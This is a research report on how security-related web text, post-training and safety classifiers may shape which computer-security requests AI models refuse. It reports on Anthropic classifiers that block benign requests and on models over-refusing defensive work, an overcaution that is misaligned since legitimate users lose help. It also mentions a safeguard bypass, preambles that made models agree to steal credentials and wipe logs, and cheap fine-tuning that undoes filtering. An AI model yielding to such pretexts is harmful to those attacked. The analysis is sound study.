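# How Security Training Material on the Web Shapes What AI Models Refuse

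## How web text becomes a decision to refuse a security request

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that developers collect from the web. Some of that text teaches people how to break into computers, and its publishers often present it as education, professional training or defence. The models answer some questions about computer security and refuse others, and the training text may affect which ones they refuse. For example, a model trained on attack techniques that mostly appear in coursework might treat a request for one as coursework. Evidence is needed to establish whether this happens, and whether people who say they are studying or defending are usually telling the truth.

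An incident responder, who cleans up after a break-in, might ask a model how a known piece of malware survives a reboot. Security workers call this ability persistence, and much malware achieves it by adding itself to the list of programs that the operating system starts automatically. The responder needs the answer because deleting the malicious file achieves little while a start-up entry can bring it back. An intruder who wants another program to survive a reboot needs the same answer and could ask for it in the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this case, the prompt "how does this persistence mechanism work?", to explain why models refuse requests from people who are defending a network.

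A stated purpose is the reason that a requester or a document gives for wanting or teaching a technique, such as a course, a defence job or research. An authorisation claim is a statement, made without proof, that the user has permission to do the work. A pretext is a false stated purpose given to obtain help. Stated purposes are hard to judge mainly because a pretext reads the same as an honest purpose.

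### Text that serves both sides

Dual-use security content is text or code about attack techniques that is useful to both defenders and attackers. It includes courses and certifications. The Certified Ethical Hacker exam tests the knowledge and tools of a malicious hacker for use in lawful work, and candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate have to break into live machines in a lab. Free tutorials teach much of the same material. Players in capture-the-flag competitions attack deliberately weakened systems and publish write-ups of how they got in. Other examples are manuals for scanning and password-testing tools, marketing posts in which security companies explain an attack and recommend their own product against it, and proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real by exploiting it.

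These kinds of text differ in how much framing they contain. Framing is the wording around technical content that gives its purpose and marks it as acceptable or not. A course page may include paragraphs on law and consent before the first command. A proof-of-concept script may have one comment line at the top, or none, and a marketing post can be nearly all framing with very little technique. Any theory about what models learn from framing will fit some of this text much better than the rest.

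Security training material has long mixed attack instructions with defensive advice. In 1993 Farmer and Venema, in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, took system administrators through a series of break-ins from the intruder's side, command by command, and explained how to close many of the holes. They stressed that they wanted to show readers "how to test the security of your own site", and warned that testing other people's machines without advance permission could bring legal action. By 1998 the paper was on a CD-ROM called *The Hacker's Encyclopedia*, in a folder named "hacking". The copy kept its defensive introduction, so the same text was presented as security advice by Farmer and Venema and as hacking material by the CD-ROM's compiler.

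*The Evolution of Ethical Hacking*, from Stay Safe Online, credits the term "ethical hacking" to John Patrick, an IBM vice president, in 1995. Sperling (2001), in *Big Blue hacker for hire*, reported that IBM would break into a customer's business for a fee and, for subscribers, try again twice a month. "We call this ethical hacking," Patrick explained. The customer's consent made it ethical, even though the methods could be the same as an intruder's. But consent is an agreement between two parties, and a piece of text can only state that it exists.

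### What each stage of training can add to a refusal

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Over a huge corpus, the model learns techniques, because these help it predict text about them. It also learns what tends to follow a particular framing. If pages that open with "for educational purposes only" tend to go on to describe the technique, then a base model, which has only had pretraining, will tend to do the same. This tendency comes from learning how documents continue and need not reflect any view about who deserves an answer.

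Developers describe their training data only in outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web data, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, all of which is cleaned and filtered. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 also reports using public internet data and applying safety classifiers to the data. Data filtering, the removal of chosen documents or tokens before training, is therefore ordinary practice, but these outlines do not show how a company treats a penetration-testing course. A model can also gain security skills that its developer did not target. Anthropic writes that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities" and not from targeted training.

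Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, in whole or in part. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The developer writes a detailed policy, derives examples from it with the help of people and other models, and trains the model on those examples. Post-training can therefore teach the model to respond differently depending on a request's stated purpose. If the policy permits malware analysis for defenders, the examples will pair defensive wording with helpful answers, and the model will learn that pairing whether or not it appeared in web text. An explanation of refusals based on web text has to account for them better than this simpler one does.

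Refusal policies also change for reasons unrelated to the corpus. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from all-or-nothing refusals, which it considered a bad fit for dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity, towards answers that give general help but leave out dangerous detail. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

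The last step is the safety classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous, even where the main model would have answered. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably benign, and concedes that users experience this as the model refusing reasonable requests. Such refusals can change in weeks for reasons unrelated to the pretraining corpus. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

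Classifiers are also trained. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic revised a classifier's written rules, made new training data from them and retrained it. The retrained classifier blocked far fewer benign biology requests. Anthropic lists access controls, the model's own safety training and offline monitoring as further layers of protection. Users of a commercial product may not know which layer caused a refusal, although Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when it has blocked a request.

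### Knowing, judging and refusing

A model's knowledge of a technique, its judgement of a request, and its decision to refuse or comply can each change without the others changing. A model knows a technique if it can explain it or carry it out when nothing prevents it from doing so. It also judges whether a request is legitimate or harmful, and researchers measure that judgement by asking the model directly or by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

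Commercial releases provide the clearest case of refusals changing while a model's knowledge stays the same. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, which are looser on Mythos for users the company has vetted. So when Fable blocks a request that Mythos would answer, missing knowledge isn't the reason. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the refusals of GPT-6 Astra's general release either. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this release reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

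A model that lacks the knowledge to answer can appear to refuse. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, including statements of inability, and also counted generic advice without actionable detail as refusal. That is reasonable for capable commercial models. But if a model's developers had filtered security text out of its training data, the same scoring would count its answers as refusals when they were vague only because the model didn't know enough to help.

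A model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The best evidence that judgement and refusal are separate in this way is from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded activations in open Llama and Qwen models at two places in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole input, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction. Harmful instructions that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless ones that it accepted formed another. Harmless requests that the model refused lay nearer the accepted harmless ones at the end of the instruction, but nearer the refused harmful ones at the end of the input.

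The team also tested cause and effect by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations during a run. They took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is itself a word of refusal, so a push towards refusal would favour it whether or not the model judged the request harmful. The change to "Certainly" does not have this problem. A reader raised a related worry in a comment on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the team replied that "refusal direction" is mainly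 a functional name for whatever produces refusal wording.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can also change whether a model refuses a request without much changing whether it judges the request harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal harmfulness signal.

The practical value of that signal is less clear. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors built on it perform no better than the model's own behaviour when both have the same false-alarm rate. The same paper cites Karne (2026), in which guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones, apparently because explicit wording triggers both the flag and the refusal. Judgement and refusal therefore coincide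 in most cases, and only atypical requests show the difference between them.

If a change to a model alters how often it refuses, the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model's judgement has changed or is intact but no longer determines the response. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about encoded prompts and notes that the two cases need opposite remedies: better safety data if the judgement is damaged, or a repair downstream of the judgement if it is intact. The paper tried to tell the two apart with an internal probe but withdrew the attempt.

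### The causal claim, link by link

The claim that security training material shapes what models refuse is a chain:

1. The corpus contains attack techniques framed as education, certification, marketing or defence.
2. In pretraining, the model learns to associate that framing with legitimacy.
3. The association survives post-training.
4. The association changes which requests the model refuses.

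The claim fails if any link between web text and refusal fails. As of December 2026, no known study removes or reframes security text in pretraining and then measures refusals of security requests. The evidence therefore consists of separate findings, each relevant to only one or perhaps two links.

A researcher can determine whether the framing is present in an open corpus by sorting its documents by subject and framing, then counting how often attack techniques come with a stated purpose. Commercial corpora are private, so applying the result to models trained on them is an extrapolation. Counting also can't establish that a model learned anything from the text.

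Testing for a learned association requires base models. Ideally, a developer would train two on the same techniques, one with the educational framing and one without, and compare how they judge the same requests. Deleting the documents is easier, but it removes the techniques along with the framing. Fine-tuning an existing model on extra documents is easier still, but text concentrated late in training may affect the model differently from the same text spread through pretraining. Prompting an existing base model with and without a stated purpose can reveal an association but not its origin.

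To test whether the association survives, the developer would put both models through identical post-training and measure their judgements again. Either result is plausible. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* cites the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly shapes the format of their responses. If that is right, an association learned from the web has a good chance of lasting. Campbell and colleagues suspect something closer to a reversal, because attackers so often pose as security researchers that models may learn to treat claims of authorisation as a trick. In their data, requests with such claims were refused more often. The activation experiments by Zhao's team cannot settle this because they covered only models that had already been through post-training.

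Measuring the effect on refusals requires comparing how much a stated purpose lowers each model's refusal rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model trained on wrapped text refuses 40% of bare requests and 25% of the same requests with a stated purpose, while the model trained on unwrapped text goes from 40% to 35%. Stating a purpose lowers the refusal rate by 15 points in the first model and 5 in the second, and the 10-point difference is the effect of framing in the corpus. The test set has to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a model that refuses everything will appear careful.

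Tests of deployed models show the result of training but not which stage produced it. Linder and colleagues asked three frontier models to search cloud storage for credentials, download them and wipe the logs. All three refused under one preamble and complied under another. The framing of the request clearly affected their decisions, but that sensitivity could have come from web text, post-training or both. Comparing models from the same developer leaves the same uncertainty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and the difference could have arisen at any stage.

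Campbell and colleagues come closest to asking where the refusal boundary comes from. They trained classifiers to predict which prompts three models from 2024 had refused, and scored each classifier by its chance of ranking a refused prompt above an answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only attack vocabulary and authorisation claims scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the prompt's whole meaning scored 0.827. Refused prompts were also close to one another. The team interprets this as closeness in meaning to harmful content, which they did not measure. They leave open what the learned boundary represents, with harmful training examples as one possibility.

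## Security text in web corpora, and refusals by base models

Security text makes up well under 1% of the web text that language models learn from. The largest count comes from *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), whose researchers needed training material for an open security assistant. They ran a classifier over FineWeb, a cleaned corpus of pages that Common Crawl archived between 2013 and 2024. It flagged about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, which they call CyberFineWeb. That is about 0.6% of FineWeb using the main text's figure of roughly 15 trillion tokens, or 0.52% using an appendix's figure of 17.2 trillion.

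The classifier's errors could distort that figure substantially. In a test on web articles, 93.8% of the documents it flagged were about security (its precision), and it found 90.2% of the security documents (its recall). If it did equally well on FineWeb, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel and the true share would be about 0.62%. But precision falls when a subject is rare, because the false alarms come from a much larger pool of other documents. The reported scores imply that about 17% of the test articles were about security and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the rest. On FineWeb it flagged only 0.51% of all documents, so its false-alarm rate there must have been lower, by an unknown amount. At a rate of 0.2%, for example, about two fifths of CyberFineWeb would not be about security, and only about a third of 1% of FineWeb's documents would be. Recall may also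 have been lower on pages unlike the test articles, in which case the true share would be higher.

A second classifier, built for Trend Micro's *PRIMUS* security datasets (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), found far less security text in the same corpus. It was trained to tell hand-picked security text from random FineWeb pages, and it scored each page from 0 to 1. Pages scoring at least 0.003 came to 15.3 billion tokens, and pages scoring at least 0.9 came to 1.21 billion. The team chose the lower cut-off after GPT-4o checked 50 texts from each band of scores and found that fewer than half of those below 0.003 were about security. The 15.3 billion tokens are about 0.1% of the corpus's 15 trillion, a sixth of the RedSage figure. Part of the gap probably comes from the classifiers' training data. RedSage's was trained on Reddit and StackExchange posts and arXiv papers, sorted by forum category,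 tag and keyword, while the Primus one was trained mainly on vulnerability records and the websites of security companies.

Much of this text is duplicated. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. When Yu and colleagues removed those too, their 15.3 billion tokens shrank to 2.57 billion. Training on the original FineWeb would repeat many of the same security pages several times, so the larger number is the better measure of how much security text a model processes.

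FineWeb also leaves out some security text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) report in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* that they built Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B from their own crawl for this reason. FineWeb's language filter tends to misclassify security pages as non-English because they are full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The team says it would discard entries from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Their crawl yielded 5.1 billion tokens, but it started from security sites and abandoned irrelevant pages, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the web is security text. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, had a milder version of the problem. A classifier of educational quality scored security text slightly below general educational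 text, so they lowered their cut-off from 2.5 to 2.2.

Filters like these probably favour a page that explains an attack in ordinary prose over a bare script or a list of payloads (the strings or code that trigger a flaw). If so, a filtered corpus contains proportionally more framing than the web does, though none of these teams measured that.

### Security prompts in post-training data

In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues searched public post-training datasets for security prompts. They began with 795 keywords and dropped 17 that caused too many false matches, such as "policy" and "sandbox". A second classifier then checked the matches.

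| Dataset | All prompts | Keyword matches | Left after second check | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 4,233,923 | 37,451 | 8,555 | 0.20% |
| Tülu 3 | 939,343 | 17,264 | 13,083 | 1.39% |
| WizardLM Evol Instruct | 70,000 | 1,479 | 1,198 | 1.71% |
| Llama-Nemotron, chat | 39,792 | 806 | 711 | 1.79% |
| Llama-Nemotron, safety | 31,426 | 216 | 170 | 0.54% |

For the last row, Weerawardhena and colleagues print 0.68%, but 170 out of 31,426 is 0.54%. The keywords are broad. One match that the paper prints from the chat set is a request for a free-verse poem about security controls as guardians of a fortress.

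The safety set matters most here, but it contains very few security prompts. A developer who used it alone would depend on the model to extend its refusals from other subjects or to draw on what it learned in pretraining. Weerawardhena's team counted prompts but not answers, so their figures don't show how many of the 170 prompts are answered with refusals. Commercial developers' sets are private and may cover security far more thoroughly.

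### What kinds of text these are

It is easier to tell what hand-picked collections contain, because their compilers list the sources. Alongside CyberFineWeb, Suryanto and colleagues assembled RedSage-Seed, a collection of 28,637 documents and 149.8 million tokens. It includes encyclopedia articles and reference frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques real attackers use. It also includes hacking tricks, payload collections, ethical-hacking tutorials and write-ups of capture-the-flag competitions. Tool manuals make up more than half of the collection, and most of them describe ordinary command-line programs.

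The compilers class 4,032 of the documents as offensive skills. These make up 14% of the documents but 25% of the tokens, since write-ups and tutorials are long. Without the tool manuals, offensive material would be 58% of what remains. The compilers wanted to teach an assistant offensive skills, so these proportions shouldn't be taken as representative of the web. The category is also narrower than its name suggests, because the compilers count ATT&CK as knowledge and the manuals for Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, as tools.

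Hacking Articles and Null Byte, two sites that RedSage's bibliography describes as offering ethical-hacking tutorials, supply about 63% of the offensive tokens in this collection. This hints that most of its attack instruction is framed as ethical hacking, though individual pages may go straight to the commands without that framing.

The nearest thing to a count of marketing text comes from the hand-picked part of Primus, where security companies' websites supply 65.8 million of 190.9 million tokens. That text includes product descriptions, but also company profiles, FAQs and technical documentation.

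### Sorting text by intent

None of these counts measures how often a text claims an educational or defensive purpose, because the classifiers sort pages only by subject.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring security text in web corpora, because it sorts pages by intent as well as topic. The researchers used GPT-4o to label 3 million pages from Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4, an older corpus. In each of five areas of harm, a page could be Safe (unrelated to the harm), Topical (a neutral discussion of it) or Toxic (promoting it or giving instructions for it). Topical pages made up between 3.4% and 10.6% of the corpora, and Toxic pages between 2.1% and 4.1%. Under illegal activities, "ethical hacking tutorials" count as Topical, with an IBM page as the example, while guides to financial fraud count as Toxic. But that category combines hacking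 with fraud and drugs, so the study gives no separate figure for security text. The labels are also rough, with precision and recall both at 0.77 for Toxic pages on illegal activities, measured on a test set with only 21 such pages.

A more basic difficulty is that the scheme defines Topical pages partly by the label "ethical". A tutorial that presents itself as ethical hacking qualifies as Topical, while the same commands on a page without that introduction might not. Mendu's team recommend keeping Topical pages and removing Toxic ones. A developer who followed that advice would keep attack techniques that come with a good reason and discard some that come without one. The remaining corpus would associate attack techniques with legitimate purposes more closely than the web does, and the causal claim is about this same association.

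Developers screen code differently from other text. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the team behind StarCoder 2, a code-writing model, scanned its training files with the antivirus program ClamAV and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. The scan did not depend on an author's stated reasons for writing the code. Antivirus programs compare files with signatures of known malware, so most proof-of-concept code would probably have passed, and the figure does not estimate how much exploit code the corpus held.

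### What platforms allow to stay online

Website owners decide what a crawler can find before any developer filters a corpus. GitHub, the largest host of public code, is the clearest example, and developers train models on code from it. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open corpus that also summarises other developers' disclosures, lists GitHub code among the sources for Meta's LLaMA 1.

In March 2021 GitHub took down a proof-of-concept exploit for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws that attackers were already using. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021), the widespread criticism that followed led directly to a new policy. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) permits dual-use security content and adds, "We assume positive intention and use of these projects". GitHub's current rule, *Active Malware or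 Exploits*, justifies this by the "educational value" of publishing such work. GitHub forbids using the platform to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. If people abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict access, usually by requiring a login, which makes a public crawler unlikely to reach the code.

The current rule also recommends, but does not require, that owners describe potentially harmful content in a disclaimer, either in the project's README file or in the code comments. This makes disclaimers weaker evidence of what their authors intend, since someone may add one only because the host suggests it or because similar projects have one. Whatever the reason, the disclaimer still appears alongside exploit code in any training data that includes the project.

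### Base models that refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 research post, found that base models refuse many harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. The team gave Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B 100 harmful instructions each, mostly formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and counted completions that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary, so the base models weren't just producing apologies at random.

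As the team warns, the exact rates deserve little weight because small changes to the prompt affect them so much. A follow-up test in the comments used Pythia 12B, an older open model. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt opened with a sentence describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, often with replies that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help.

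A base model's refusal is a prediction of what a character called "assistant" would say next. One commenter remarked that the same model would probably predict a less scrupulous reply from a "henchman". By that reasoning, it might also predict that the assistant is more likely to answer when the user is a student on a security course. The second link of the causal chain requires this association, but the experiment didn't vary the user's stated purpose. The 48% also covers harmful requests of all kinds, with no separate rate for security.

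Later work suggests that most refusals still come from post-training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured refusals of culturally sensitive questions across 26 models. Most base models refused few questions, although the base version of OLMo-32B refused 20.5% of the most sensitive ones. Refusals rose with each stage of post-training. These rates aren't comparable with the 48% because the questions were about culture, not requests for help with a crime.

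### Do chatbot transcripts explain it?

Base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts rather than from ordinary web text. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users posted conversations online, including refusals, and later web crawls collected them. Such text does seem to have reached base models. Lin, a researcher who built a demonstration for chatting with base models, reported that the base version of Llama 3 8B often names OpenAI as its maker, although Meta built it. Transcripts could account for a good part of the refusals by Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which were both trained after ChatGPT's release.

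A model can learn to refuse without training on any ChatGPT transcripts. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, though *Dolma* records that the model's Common Crawl pages date from 2017 to 2020 and its Wikipedia text from the summer of 2022. Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, a corpus published in 2020, also refused some. According to the 2024 post, Qi and colleagues independently found that the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022, refuses too.

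The transcripts may still have changed how models refuse. Gemma and Qwen often sounded like chatbots, while LLaMA 1 was short and blunt. When the team steered LLaMA 1 towards refusal, it often said that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. The team's best guess is that this wording comes from people online, who very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. That explains the wording better than it explains why harmful requests draw this response so much more often than harmless ones.

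The models also differed internally. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the refusal direction from the base model's activations almost eliminated its refusals, and a direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base model. Post-training had apparently strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction did not stop the refusals. The difference might come from transcripts in the newer corpora, LLaMA 1's weaker abilities, or changes in how developers pretrain models, but the team couldn't separate these explanations.

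Refusals by base models may also come from developers' choices about training data. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, and that Qwen 2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, which may also be true of Qwen 1.5. Some developers now go further. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes having a model rewrite the FineWeb texts with the worst safety scores, including some about malware and hacking, as conversations in which an assistant declines and explains why. A base model trained on such conversations may refuse a hacking request because its developer intended it to, so a refusal from a recent base model is poor evidence of the web's influence unless its training data is known.

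Deliberately adding a particular kind of text to pretraining data allows a comparison between models trained with and without it, which the other observations do not provide. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to pretraining text and tested the base models before any fine-tuning. Attempts to draw out harmful completions succeeded 9.89% of the time on the ordinary model, 2.92% with the reflections and 1.01% with a variant of the method. Commentary in pretraining text can therefore change what a base model will continue. However, these reflections were written to discourage harm, whereas a security course's opening paragraph on law and consent is meant to make the instructions that follow acceptable.

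## Experiments that filter a subject out of pretraining

Researchers can also remove text from pretraining data and measure what the model loses. They have done this with biology, medicine, toxic language and viral proteins. None of these experiments removed text about computer security, though developers have also tried to limit their models' cyber skills. The experiments still help test the causal claim, because they show how much a model's knowledge of a subject, its ability to recognise that subject and its readiness to refuse depend on pretraining text. But they can't isolate the effect of framing, because a filter removes the framing along with the content.

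### How filtering works

Most of the experiments follow the same procedure:

1. Researchers label a sample of text as belonging to the unwanted subject or not, and train a classifier on the labels.
2. They run the classifier over the corpus, which gives each document or token a score, and choose a threshold above which text counts as unwanted.
3. They remove the text above the threshold, or they mask it, which means leaving it in place but not training the model to predict it.
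4. They train a model from scratch on the result.
5. They train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered corpus and compare the two.

A low filtering threshold catches more of the unwanted subject but also discards more unrelated text. The experiment also needs an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data, because a small model may be bad at medicine whatever its training data.

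Document filtering keeps or removes whole pages, while token filtering decides about each token separately. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, preferred token filtering because many pages mix subjects. In FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, their document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages on pages about other subjects.

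A token classifier has to take the surrounding words into account because, as Rathi and Radford point out, "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. They labelled their sample with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret, and marked tokens that strongly activated medical features. Then they trained a small classifier to reproduce those labels, which it did with an error rate of about 11%.

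They treated the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. With token removal, a placeholder replaces each one, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them.

### Removing biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included a larger share of instructional and specialist text.

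The filter had two stages. The first kept any page that contained fewer than two key terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. In the second, a classifier checked the remaining pages and removed those it scored as dangerous. Because the classifier processed only those pages, it used less than 1% as much computation as training did.

The team used the keyword list alone for the first 500 billion tokens, removing 8.42% of the documents. They then trained two versions with different filters in the last phase. The "strong" filter still used keywords alone and removed 9.36% of that phase's documents. The "weak" filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the keywords flagged. A keyword filter for security would probably also discard plenty of harmless text, because defenders and attackers use the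 same terms.

The team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology, as a proxy for the models' dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on this test, so the team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably reduce scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

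O'Brien's team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

A filter can't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included an abstract containing the answer to a biology question, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A security assistant with web search could look up an attack, so filtering alone would not stop it from helping.

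*Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering a subject out of pretraining data can keep a model from learning it. The team gave the models no instruction tuning and tested them on exam questions, so the results do not show how filtering affects refusals.

### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

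Their main measure is the compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training computation divided by the estimated computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, the slowdown exceeded 7,000, meaning that it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of only about 30.

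Loss may exaggerate the effect, because masking acts directly on it. But the filtered models also scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little in biology and kept their scores in unrelated subjects. The token-filtered models gave far fewer correct answers to open questions about health than the unfiltered model did, and one of their answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

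Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that filtering "scales favorably" for models of up to 5 billion parameters. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from search results.

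### How cheaply further training restores a subject

Filtering resists retraining better than post-training safeguards do, but a determined user can still undo it with relatively little training. O'Brien's team concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect a shortage of good training data to be the greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

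In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computation.

Their own experiment, published in October 2026, used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words by predicting amino acids that the researchers have hidden. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap widened as the models grew, with the filtered models gaining only 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins.

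Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Maiwald's team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact trend with size is uncertain. They also left out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are public. Security tutorials and competition write-ups are also mostly public, so the data shortage that O'Brien's team hope for in biology would offer little protection in security.

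Restoring the ability to predict medical text took even less data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model did, and the token-filtered model needed about 230,000. They also tried regularly training a model during pretraining to get worse at predicting the removed medical documents, which raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens.

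These amounts are thousands or hundreds of times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, largely because the studies measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, and it probably does so well before it can answer exam questions. The results also differ on whether larger models need more tokens to recover. They did in the protein study, but in Glarou and Jaggi's, recovering from document filtering took around 100,000 tokens at every model size, even though the larger models had trained on far more text.

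If a little text can restore a filtered subject, text from late in training may matter as much as the web corpus. A developer who filtered attack techniques out of pretraining might restore much of what was removed by including some security examples in post-training. This is an inference from experiments on medicine and proteins, but it gives reason to doubt that a model's knowledge of security depends only on what its developer collected from the web.

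### Teaching filtered models to refuse

A model without knowledge of a subject might be harder to teach when to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this with their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat. They fine-tuned each model to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal answer to general instructions, with the medical ones removed. They then gave the models new prompts of both kinds and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the refusals. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

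The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model with loss masking refused slightly fewer of them. Neither showed a notable increase in refusals of general instructions. The model with document filtering refused general instructions almost as often as health questions.

So a pretraining filter can change how a model responds to identical refusal training. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments for a connection between pretraining text and later refusals. But the filter removed medical content, and the experiment does not show whether presenting the same content as education or defence would affect refusals.

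The poor result for document filtering also depends partly on how the model expresses a refusal. In a second version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few general instructions and performed only slightly worse than the unfiltered model overall. Token removal still gave the best results.

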